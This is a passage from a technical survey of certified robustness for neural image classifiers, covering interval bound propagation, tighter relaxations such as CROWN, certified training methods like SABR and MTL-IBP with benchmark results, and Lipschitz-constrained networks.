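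3. The ReLUs leave both intervals unchanged, since neither contains a negative number.
4. The lower bound on the margin uses the smallest h₂ and the largest h₁, which gives 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

This bound is negative, so IBP fails to certify the network, even though the network is robust. Both ReLUs stay active throughout the ball, so the margin equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5. Since x₂ is at least 0.3, the margin is at least 0.1.

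Each interval is exact on its own. The first unit reaches 0.4, but only at the input (0.7, 0.3), and the second falls to 0.8, but only at (0.5, 0.3). No input produces both values, because x₁ can't be 0.7 and 0.5 at once. IBP keeps only an interval for each unit and doesn't track that the two units share their inputs, so its bound allows for this impossible combination. Backward linear bounds, as in CROWN, express the margin in terms of the pixels and would give exactly 0.1 here.

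The same loss is visible in the weights. The margin at the original input is 0.3. IBP subtracts ε times the sum of the four weights' absolute values, which is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. In the true margin, the two weights on x₁ cancel and the two on x₂ add up to 2, so an attacker can lower the margin by at most 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

The excess grows with depth, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) also points out, because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide. In the example, the possible pairs (h₁, h₂) form a tilted square, but any further layer would start from the IBP box around it, which has twice the area. Suppose every layer rotates its two inputs by 45° and all units stay on. Each rotation keeps the true set the same size but multiplies the IBP half-widths by √2, so after ten layers the box is 32 times as wide as the true set. A 2024 analysis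 cited in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) attributes the looseness of IBP on trained networks to this growth, called the wrapping effect.

### Skipping the last layer

Part of this loss is easy to avoid at the last linear layer, because no ReLU follows it and a proof of robustness needs only the differences between logits. Gowal and colleagues therefore subtract the weights of each wrong class from those of the true class, then apply the interval rule once to the result.

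For example, suppose the logits in the network above are 2h₂ for the true class A and h₁ + h₂ + 0.5 for class B. The margin is still h₂ − h₁ − 0.5. Separate intervals for the logits would be [1.6, 2.4] for A and [1.3, 2.1] for B, which give the margin a lower bound of 1.6 − 2.1 = −0.5. This bound is looser because it uses h₂ = 0.8 for A and h₂ = 1.2 for B. Subtracting the weights first brings the bound back to −0.1.

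### A loss on the worst-case logits

To train with these bounds, Gowal and colleagues form a set of worst-case logits, in which the true class has its lowest possible value and every other class its highest. Usually no single image in the ball produces all of these values together. The cross-entropy on them is therefore at least as high as the loss under any attack within the radius. The training loss mixes it with the ordinary loss:

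loss = κ · L(ordinary logits, y) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case logits, y)

Here L is the cross-entropy, y is the true label and κ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting κ to 1 gives ordinary training.

In the worked example, the margin is 0.3 at the original input and 0.1 at the worst input in the ball, and IBP's lower bound on it is −0.1. With two classes, the cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(−margin)), so the three losses are 0.554, 0.644 and 0.744. Adversarial training may underestimate the true worst-case loss of 0.644, while IBP overestimates it. With κ = ½, the training loss is the average of 0.554 and 0.744, or 0.649. Backpropagation gives its gradient with respect to the weights.

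DiffAI had used a different loss based on the softplus function, a smooth version of the ReLU. Gowal and colleagues measured how much each change helped on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, training every version ten times. For their smallest network, the median IBP bound on the error was 30.09% with the softplus loss and separate logit intervals. Skipping the last layer lowered it to 26.21%, and switching to cross-entropy as well lowered it to 24.94%. For their largest network, the two changes together lowered it only from 18.32% to 16.33%, which suggests that larger networks can adapt to a cruder bound.

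### Why the radius has to start at zero

Before training, the intervals are far too wide to be useful. Shi and colleagues calculated how much the average width grows at each layer of a network with random weights. A linear layer with n inputs multiplies the average width by n times the average size of a weight, and the ReLU then halves it. Under Xavier initialisation, a standard way to choose the starting weights, the combined factor is √n/4. The largest layer in their experiments had 32,768 inputs, so it made the intervals about 45 times as wide. The intervals widen because standard initialisations rely on positive and negative terms cancelling to keep ordinary signals at a stable size, and half-widths are never negative, so they add up instead.

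With such wide intervals, the worst-case loss depends much more on the widths than on the image. A network can quickly reduce this loss by giving nearly the same output for every image, which makes the intervals narrow but the classifier useless. When Gowal and colleagues trained on MNIST with the full radius of 0.4 from the start, no network exceeded 11.35% accuracy. Labelling every image "1" gives the same accuracy, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are ones.

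To solve this, they begin with ordinary training and then raise ε gradually from zero. At ε = 0 the intervals have no width, so the worst-case logits equal the ordinary ones. As ε rises, κ falls from 1 to either 0.5 or 0, whichever gives the better result. The table shows the schedules in training steps, each of which updates the weights once.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Raising ε and lowering κ | Total steps |
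|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

The final training radius can be larger than the test radius. For example, the best MNIST network for a test radius of 0.2 or 0.3 was trained at 0.4.

Even with a gradual schedule, IBP training tends to switch units off permanently. If the upper bound on a unit's input is negative, the unit outputs zero for every image in the ball and its interval has no width, so turning units off is an easy way to tighten the bounds. Shi and colleagues found that IBP-trained networks had many more units that were always off than always on, especially after a short schedule. Too many inactive units leave the network with little capacity to tell classes apart.

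### Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Gowal and colleagues trained three convolutional networks of different sizes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The sizes below are for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Hidden units | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 8,300 | 471,000 |
| Medium | 4 | 47,000 | 1.2 million |
| Large | 5 | 230,000 | 17 million |

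They compared IBP with ordinary training, PGD adversarial training and a 2018 method by Wong and colleagues that computes Wong and Kolter's dual bounds faster. That method was still too slow for the large network.

A network trained on one kind of bound is often easy to verify only with that bound. To compare methods fairly, Gowal and colleagues therefore checked the trained networks with the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues rather than with each method's own bounds, allowing ten minutes per image. If the solver ran out of time, they tried a linear relaxation, and if that failed too, they counted the image as an error. The resulting verified error, which is 100% minus the certified accuracy, is an upper bound on the true error.

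The table gives the results, in per cent, of the best IBP network at each radius. The last column gives the lowest verified error that the paper lists for any other method.

| Dataset and radius | Clean error | Error under PGD | Verified error, IBP bounds alone | Verified error, solver | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06 | 2.11 | 2.92 | 2.23 | 3.01 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 1.66 | 3.90 | 4.53 | 4.48 | 7.27 |
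| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66 | 6.12 | 8.21 | 8.05 | 19.32 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 1.66 | 10.34 | 15.01 | 14.88 | none listed |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84 | 45.09 | 55.88 | 49.98 | 46.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51 | 65.23 | 68.44 | 67.96 | 73.33 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 14.82 | 32.46 | 39.35 | 37.60 | 37.56 |

The largest gain is on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where the verified error fell from 19.32% to 8.05%. The 19.32% came from Xiao and colleagues, who trained networks to have few uncertain ReLUs so that a solver could check them quickly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wong and colleagues had published a verified error of 78.22%. The 73.33% in the table comes from another team, who used a slightly smaller radius of 7.65/255, so the comparison with IBP's 67.96% if anything favours the older method.

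IBP did worse at the small radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Its verified error was 49.98%, while Wong and colleagues had published 46.11%. When Gowal and colleagues trained networks with Wong and colleagues' method, they got 49.96%, almost the same as IBP. But IBP needed the large network to come this close. On the medium network its verified error was 54.78%, against a published 46.59% for Wong and colleagues with an equivalent architecture. Tighter bounds therefore seem to be worth the extra computation when the radius is small.

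Training for these proofs greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. At 8/255, the IBP network misclassified 50.51% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 16.66% for an ordinarily trained network. Under PGD, it made fewer errors than the adversarially trained networks in the same experiment, 65.23% against 75.95%. However, under a 20-step attack, it made more errors than the original network of Madry and colleagues, 60.1% against 52.96%. At this radius, adversarial training still gave better empirical robustness, but without a proof.

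### Training time and a first result on ImageNet

Gowal and colleagues timed one epoch, or pass through the training images, for the small network on MNIST with the same graphics processor.

| Training method | Time per epoch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 seconds |
| IBP | 3.5 seconds |
| PGD adversarial training, 7 steps | 8.5 seconds |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 minutes |

IBP is faster than adversarial training because it needs only two extra passes through the network, while each of the seven PGD steps needs a forward and a backward pass. It is about 34 times as fast as the method of Wong and colleagues. But much of the time saved went into longer training. The best CIFAR-10 networks trained for 3,200 epochs on 32 cores of Google's machine-learning chips. A shorter run of 350 epochs with smaller batches had a verified error of 71.70% at 8/255, compared with 67.96% for the longer run.

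IBP requires little computation, which also made it possible to try ImageNet, with all 1,000 classes but the photographs shrunk to 64×64 pixels. The network had 1.8 million hidden units, almost eight times as many as the large network for CIFAR-10. At a radius of 1/255, its verified error was 93.87%. A complete solver would have been too slow for this network, so the figure comes from the IBP bounds alone.

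The certified accuracy of 6.13% is well above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, and Gowal and colleagues knew of no earlier proof of robustness to norm-bounded changes on ImageNet. But the network misclassified 84.04% of the unaltered images, too many for it to be useful as a classifier. Ordinary training gave an error of 48.84% on the same images. An adversarially trained network misclassified 51.52% of the unaltered images and 70.03% of the images attacked with PGD.

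### How training tightens the bounds

After training, the intervals often certify nearly as many images as the solver, which needs much more computation. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the verified error is 68.44% with IBP alone and 67.96% with the solver, a difference of 48 of the 10,000 test images. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the difference is 16 images.

This is possible because different weights can give the same margin but different interval bounds. In the worked example, the margin was 2x₂ − 0.5 throughout the ball, but the network computed it from two units whose dependence on x₁ cancelled out. A network with a single unit h = ReLU(2x₂) and a margin of h − 0.5 has the same margin there. Its interval for h is [0.6, 1.0], so IBP gives a lower bound of exactly 0.1 on the margin and certifies the network. The worst-case loss is 0.644 for this network and 0.744 for the original, so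 training on that loss favours weights that don't rely on cancellation.

Gowal and colleagues observed this in a small network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units. They sampled many inputs from the ball around a training point and plotted the resulting outputs with the box from IBP. At the start the box was much larger than the set of outputs, but over 800 training steps it shrank to fit more closely.

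The bounds don't always become this tight. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verified error is 55.88% with IBP alone and 49.98% with the solver, a difference of 590 images. The worst-case loss penalises wide intervals in proportion to the radius, so training with a small radius probably discourages cancellation less. The solver can then certify many images that the interval bounds can't.

In principle, requiring tight intervals need not restrict what a network can compute. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* cites a 2020 proof that networks certified with intervals can approximate any continuous function, but also cites a 2022 proof that certification with intervals has fundamental limits. Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them. Gowal and colleagues found that most first-layer weights in their IBP networks were close to zero, and concluded that the method strongly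 limits a network's capacity.

A larger network can make up for some of this. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verified error was 72.93% for the small network, 72.33% for the medium one and 67.96% for the large one. But larger networks also start with wider intervals, so increasing ε gradually matters more. Certified training still relies on IBP, but according to Melis and colleagues, the best current methods combine it with adversarial training so that they restrict the network less.

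## Certified training after interval bounds

Training with bounds tighter than interval bounds usually gives worse networks, even though interval bounds are the loosest in common use. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional MNIST network with five relaxations, then certified each network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 with the relaxation used to train it. To measure tightness, they applied all five relaxations to one ordinarily trained network and took the area under each curve of certified accuracy against radius, which is larger for tighter relaxations.

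| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox: intervals for uncertain ReLUs, everything else exact | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| Intervals for hidden units, CROWN for the output | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| Wong and Kolter's dual bounds | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255, interval bounds certified 29.0% of the images. The other methods certified between 20.0% and 24.3%, except for CROWN, which ran out of memory.

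### Why tighter bounds are harder to train on

On any given network, hBox certifies every image that intervals certify, so hBox with its best weights must certify at least as many images as intervals with theirs. Since hBox still did worse, training must have failed to find its best weights. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of the tighter relaxations.

CROWN's bounds can jump as the weights change. When a ReLU's input z could be positive or negative, CROWN bounds its output h from below with either the line h = z or the line h = 0, and a small change in the weights can switch it from one to the other. Take an input x between −1 and 1, a single weight w and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the smallest output is exactly 1, and interval bounds give 1. CROWN also gives 1 while w is zero or negative. Once w is positive, CROWN uses the line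 h = x + w, which can be as low as w − 1, so the bound on the output becomes w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to almost 0 as w rises past zero. At w = 0.1 the gradient points towards a larger w, away from the values at or below zero where the bound is 1.

The other property is sensitivity to small changes in the weights. The upper line over an uncertain ReLU has slope u/(u − l), and both u and l depend on the weights of earlier layers. As layers are added, the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials whose degree grows quickly. With three linear layers of 100 units, the degree in the size of a step in the first layer's weights can reach 60,000 for CROWN and the dual bounds, whereas interval bounds are piecewise linear in the same step. Ratios of such high-degree polynomials can have many poor local optima.

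Tighter bounds help when little else changes. Jovanović and colleagues widened every interval before each ReLU by a fixed amount, which keeps the bounds continuous. Certified accuracy on MNIST was 85.4% with a widening of 0.01, 80.0% with 1 and 45.4% with 3. But when they modified the tighter relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, they often made another property worse, and none of the modified versions beat intervals.

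### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and poor local optima in the loss make training with tighter bounds less effective, smoothing the loss should allow these bounds to outperform looser ones. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to the weights. This average is continuous and differentiable everywhere. They estimated its gradient by comparing the loss at 128 pairs of opposite changes. The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, for a small convolutional network. The same complete verifier checked every network.

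| Dataset and radius | Intervals, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | CROWN, smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 22.19 |

Smoothing reversed the ranking at the two small radii. At the large radii, intervals with ordinary gradients still performed better, and on CIFAR-10 smoothing did not help CROWN at all. This may be partly because 128 random directions cover very little of the space of weights. A faster version averages ordinary gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights. With it, a CIFAR-10 network of 1.25 million weights reached 59.34% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 56.36% for the best interval-based method on the same architecture. But CROWN bounds were too computationally demanding for the seven-layer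 network that most researchers use, which has about 17 million weights and reaches over 64% certified accuracy with interval-based training. Poor optimisation therefore explains the paradox well at small radii, but something else may contribute at large radii.

### What interval training does to the weights

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied why such loose bounds work so well in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. They defined propagation tightness as the width of the smallest box around the network's true outputs divided by the width of the box from IBP. In the two-unit network of the previous section, the margin could vary by at most 0.2 in either direction and IBP gave a bound of 0.4, so the tightness was 0.5.

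For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the true half-widths are |W₂W₁|ε and the IBP half-widths are |W₂||W₁|ε. They are equal only if, for every input and output, all the paths through the hidden units push the output in the same direction. In a network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, this condition leaves only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in W₂W₁ free, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10.

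Random weights are far from meeting this condition. With 500 hidden units, the expected tightness of two random linear layers is 0.056, and it falls exponentially with depth. Training on interval bounds (IBP) raises tightness. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a four-layer network had a tightness of 0.803 and a clean accuracy of 63.0% after IBP training, compared with 0.001 and 81.2% after adversarial training.

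At a small radius, a network does not need tight interval bounds to reach high certified accuracy if the verifier is strong enough. COLT attacks the hidden layers during training and uses no interval bounds in training. At 2/255, the interval bounds of its network had a tightness of only 0.009, but its published certified accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 51.3% for IBP. At 8/255, IBP did better, 31.0% to COLT's 26.7%. Most later methods keep the interval bounds but reduce their influence on the weights.

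### CROWN-IBP and a shorter warm-up

CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, uses intervals to bound the hidden units and then a single backward pass of CROWN to bound the output. The cost grows in proportion to the depth of the network, while the cost of full CROWN grows with its square. According to De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, the training loss can use a mixture of two bounds:

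(1 − β) · interval bound + β · CROWN-IBP bound

As the radius grows during training, β falls from 1 to 0, so training starts with the tighter bound, when the intervals are still very loose, and ends with the bound that is easier to optimise. Fixing β at 1 gives the method in the third row of the first table, which did worse than intervals. The mixture often does better than intervals alone.

Shi and colleagues improved the start of training instead. They gave the starting weights of a layer with n inputs an average size of 2/n, which cancels the layer-to-layer growth in interval width that they had calculated. They also added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's inputs using their average and spread over a batch of images, and a penalty for switching too many units off. With these changes, the radius can reach its final value in far fewer epochs. However, the smaller starting weights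 do not raise propagation tightness, because they shrink the true box and the IBP box by the same factor.

### SABR: a small box around an attack

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR, which computes interval bounds for only a small part of the ball. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Run PGD to find a damaging image in the ball of radius ε.
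2. Choose a smaller box of half-width τε, where τ is a number between 0 and 1.
3. Centre the box on the attacked image, then move it just far enough towards the original to fit inside the ball.
4. Compute interval bounds for this box and train on the resulting worst-case loss.

Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels, τ is ¼ and PGD raises a pixel from 100 to 108. The small box has a half-width of 2, so its centre moves back to 106 and it covers values from 104 to 108. The method is adversarial training when τ = 0 and ordinary IBP when τ = 1.

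Small boxes help because the excess width builds up so quickly. Müller and colleagues found that most linear layers in trained networks widen intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. Small boxes also help at the ReLUs, because most units in these networks have negative inputs. A narrow interval often stays below zero, so the ReLU maps it to zero, while a wide one extends above zero and keeps some of its width. Halving the width of the intervals entering a ReLU layer therefore more than halves their average width coming out.

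On the four-layer network, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.182 for SABR at 2/255, with 75.6% clean and 57.7% certified accuracy, both well above IBP's. At 8/255, SABR's tightness was 0.950, almost as high as IBP's, and its certified accuracy was nearly the same, at 31.2% against 31.0%. Its clean accuracy was still 6 points higher.

### MTL-IBP and AD-CERT: mixing two losses

MTL-IBP, one of three similar methods that De Palma and colleagues proposed, leaves the box alone and mixes the losses:

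loss = α · verified loss + (1 − α) · adversarial loss

The verified loss is computed from interval bounds on the whole ball, and the adversarial loss from an attacked image. Gowal and colleagues had mixed the verified loss with the loss on the unaltered image. De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if adjusting one parameter moves the loss continuously from adversarial to verified, a definition SABR also meets. They argue that covering this range matters more than the exact formula, and found that a closer estimate of the true worst-case loss does not always give a better network.

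The attack can take little compute. De Palma and colleagues mostly used a single FGSM step from a random starting point. In the CTBENCH experiments, Mao and colleagues found a likely reason why this is enough. Small changes to an image switch fewer units on or off in certifiably trained networks than in adversarially trained ones, so the loss is smoother and the gradient guides the attack better.

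AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, replaces the adversarial loss with distillation from an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture. The student learns to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. The usual adversarial loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas distillation has a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the distillation loss is lowest when the student's logits for the two classes differ by log 8, or about 2.1.

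A very small weight α on the verified loss is enough. Melis and colleagues tried values between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet. Lowering α raised clean accuracy throughout this range. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply once α dropped below a certain point.

### Sound certificates from an unsound loss

A bound on the worst-case loss is sound if the true worst-case loss never exceeds it. The IBP loss is sound, but the losses of SABR, MTL-IBP and AD-CERT are not. In the previous section's example, the true worst-case loss was 0.644 and the IBP loss was 0.744. If a weak attack finds an image with a loss of 0.60, MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 gives 0.1 × 0.744 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.614, which is below the true worst-case loss.

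The training loss can't make a certificate wrong, because it is used only to choose the weights. Once training ends, a separate verifier computes sound bounds for the finished network over the whole ball around each test image, without using the training loss. A poor choice of loss can still produce a network on which the verifier proves little, as happens with adversarial training.

These methods depend on a strong verifier. De Palma and colleagues used a complete verifier to certify their MTL-IBP network on 63.24% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. Kaulen and colleagues trained a network with the same settings, but CROWN without branching certified it on only 50.09%.

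### Results with equal tuning

Researchers had often compared a new method with published figures for older ones, which came from different training schedules, settings and verifiers. For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one library, corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, tuned each method and used the same verifier for all of them. In some comparisons, older methods gained the most. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the certified accuracy of IBP rose from a published 93.10% to 93.80% in CTBENCH, while the best result among later methods rose from 93.62% to 93.95%.

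The networks also fail on many of the same images. At this radius, none of six networks trained with different methods was certifiable on 452 of the 10,000 test images, and all six were certifiable on 9,180. If their failures had been independent, the expected numbers would have been about 0 and 6,816. Some images therefore seem to be hard for every method of this kind.

The next table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent, for the seven-layer network. Kaulen and colleagues list up to two settings per method for comparison with earlier work, and the table uses the setting with the higher certified accuracy.

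| Method and source | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR (Mao and colleagues) | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
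| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR (Kaulen and colleagues) | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP (Kaulen and colleagues) | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

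With ordinary training, the same architecture reaches 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with the CTBENCH figures and reported that it had the best certified accuracy of any ReLU network in all three columns. On TinyImageNet, the retuned MTL-IBP certifies about 2.5 points more than AD-CERT, with almost the same clean accuracy. AD-CERT has not had the same retuning, so it is unclear which method is better. At 8/255, SortNet, a Lipschitz network without ReLUs, certifies 40.39%, more than any method in the table.

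### Comparing whole trade-off curves

The retuned figures come from the Pareto fronts, or trade-off curves, that Kaulen and colleagues use to compare methods. For each method, dataset and radius, they ran 300 trials in three separate searches. Each search used the results so far to predict which settings would extend the front. The searches varied the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training radius, the strength of the attack and the method's own parameters, such as τ or α.

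Running a complete verifier in every trial would have taken too long, so the search scored each network with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN bounds. α,β-CROWN then verified only the networks on the resulting front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting this limit to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 left the fronts unchanged and, for MTL-IBP at 2/255, reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

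At 8/255, retuning removed most of MTL-IBP's lead over IBP. MTL-IBP's original results were 4.4 points higher in clean accuracy and 0.5 points higher in certified accuracy than the IBP results Shi and colleagues had published. After retuning, one IBP setting reaches 52.59% clean and 35.09% certified accuracy, 1.6 and 0.2 points below MTL-IBP's 54.18% and 35.27%. All four methods have settings on the combined Pareto front, and plain IBP is among the best choices when clean accuracy matters more than certified accuracy.

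At small radii the newer methods are clearly better, though part of their published lead came from poor tuning of the older ones. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP was 7.3 points behind MTL-IBP in certified accuracy in CTBENCH and 3.6 points behind after retuning. On TinyImageNet, however, retuning increased MTL-IBP's lead over IBP from 7.9 to 9.1 points. The best CROWN-IBP settings at 2/255 kept a large share of the tighter bound until the end of training, while those at 8/255 replaced it almost completely with intervals. This matches the smoothing experiments, where tight bounds also helped only at small radii.

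All of these figures are probably too high. Like most researchers in this area, Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a separate validation set, the fronts were almost always worse.

### Limits of interval-certified networks

Certified accuracy for ReLU networks at 8/255 has stayed close to 35% through several years of new methods, and it is unclear whether interval bounds themselves are the obstacle. Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that interval-certified networks can approximate any continuous function, so the bounds need not be an obstacle in principle, but the network this requires may be too large to use.

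Mirman and colleagues proved in 2022 that interval bounds cannot be exact for functions that are not invertible at some point, for example because they fall and then rise again. A simple case is the absolute value |x|, which a network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The interval bounds are exact for x between 0.2 and 0.5, but for x between −1 and 1, each ReLU ranges from 0 to 1, so IBP gives a range of 0 to 2, although |x| never exceeds 1. The two results are compatible because Baader and colleagues allow a small error. A different network can reduce the error at such a point, but not to zero.

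Overlap between the classes would limit every certified defence, whichever bounds it uses. If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, the ε-balls around them share an image. A classifier can give that shared image only one label, so it can't be both correct and robust at both originals. In the labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues, attacks within 8/255 obscured the original class in about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images. This figure is only a rough guide to class overlap, but it suggests that overlap is far too rare to explain why certified training fails on nearly two-thirds of the images.

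## Lipschitz networks: limiting how fast the output can change

Relaxations and interval bounds have to work out, for each image, what a network can output over the ball around it. A Lipschitz constant limits the output everywhere at once. A network F that turns an image into a vector of logits is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖₂

for every pair of images x and x′. Anyone who knows such an L can turn the margin at an image directly into a safe radius.

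### From margin to radius

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the certificate that most of this work uses:

1. A change of size ε moves the logit vector by at most Lε.
2. Suppose the change lowers the true class's logit by a and raises another class's logit by b. Both are entries of the same vector, so a² + b² ≤ (Lε)².
3. Under this limit, a + b is largest when a and b both equal Lε/√2, which gives √2·Lε.
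4. The margin therefore falls by at most √2·Lε, and the prediction cannot change while ε is below margin/(√2·L).

With L = 1 and a margin of 1, the safe radius is about 0.71. If L instead limits the ℓ∞ change in the logits, every logit can move by the full Lε at the same time, so the margin can fall by 2Lε and the safe radius is margin/(2L). *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for any norm, which includes this result as a special case.

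A large margin does not by itself guarantee robustness. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. Multiplying all the logits by 100, as defensive distillation in effect did, multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant L by 100, so the certified radius stays the same.

### Multiplying the layers

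Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so researchers use an upper bound. A matrix can stretch a vector by at most its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. A ReLU never moves two values further apart, so its constant is 1. If one layer can at most double a difference and the next can at most triple it, together they can enlarge it at most sixfold. The product of the layers' largest singular values is therefore an upper bound on L.

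Szegedy and colleagues calculated these values for AlexNet, the ImageNet network of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. They found 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones. The product is about 790,000, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of about 0.000009. Changing one pixel value by one brightness level is a change of 0.004, more than 400 times that radius. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, though a small one would rule them out. They suggested penalising the bounds during training but did not try it.

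The product is loose because the direction one layer stretches most is usually not the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a largest singular value of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The median certified radius was 0.012.

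### Training against the bound

Training can reduce both the Lipschitz constant and the looseness of the bound on it. Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·c·L to every wrong logit before computing the loss, where c is the desired radius. The network then gets a low loss only when its margin is large enough to certify that radius. On the same MNIST architecture, this brought the bound down to 1.42 times the steepest slope they found and raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. However, an ℓ2 radius of 1.02 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.036. Wong and Kolter had certified more than 94% of the images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 with the same architecture.

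Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the certificate into the classifier. Their GloRo networks have an extra class that means "cannot certify". If j is the predicted class and Kᵢ bounds how fast logit i can change, the extra class has the logit

max over i ≠ j of [ logit i + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε ]

This is the highest value another class could reach relative to class j inside the ball. If class j still has the highest logit, the network certifies the prediction; otherwise it abstains. Training uses an ordinary loss in which the extra class is never the correct label.

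Both methods estimate singular values with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early would give too large a radius. This is harmless during training, but Leino and colleagues run the method to convergence before certifying anything.

Leino and colleagues proved that using a single bound on the slope for all images need not lower certified accuracy. Some researchers had expected such a bound to be too crude, because a network's slope near a typical image can be much lower than its steepest slope anywhere. The ε-balls around certified images with different labels cannot overlap, so another classifier can place its boundary halfway between the classes and use the distance to that boundary as its score, which changes at the same rate everywhere. The proof shows only that a suitable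 function exists for any finite set of images. Training may not produce it, and it may do badly on new images. On CIFAR-10, their trained network had a bound of 15.8, while the average slope they found near the images was 3.7.

### Orthogonal layers

Dividing a matrix by its largest singular value makes the layer 1-Lipschitz, but it also shrinks every other direction. Singular values of 4 and 1 become 1 and 0.25, and ten such layers that each multiply a signal by 0.25 make it about a million times smaller. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because all their singular values are 1, so they rotate and reflect vectors without changing their length.

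Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, pushed each weight matrix towards orthogonality after every training step with the update

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

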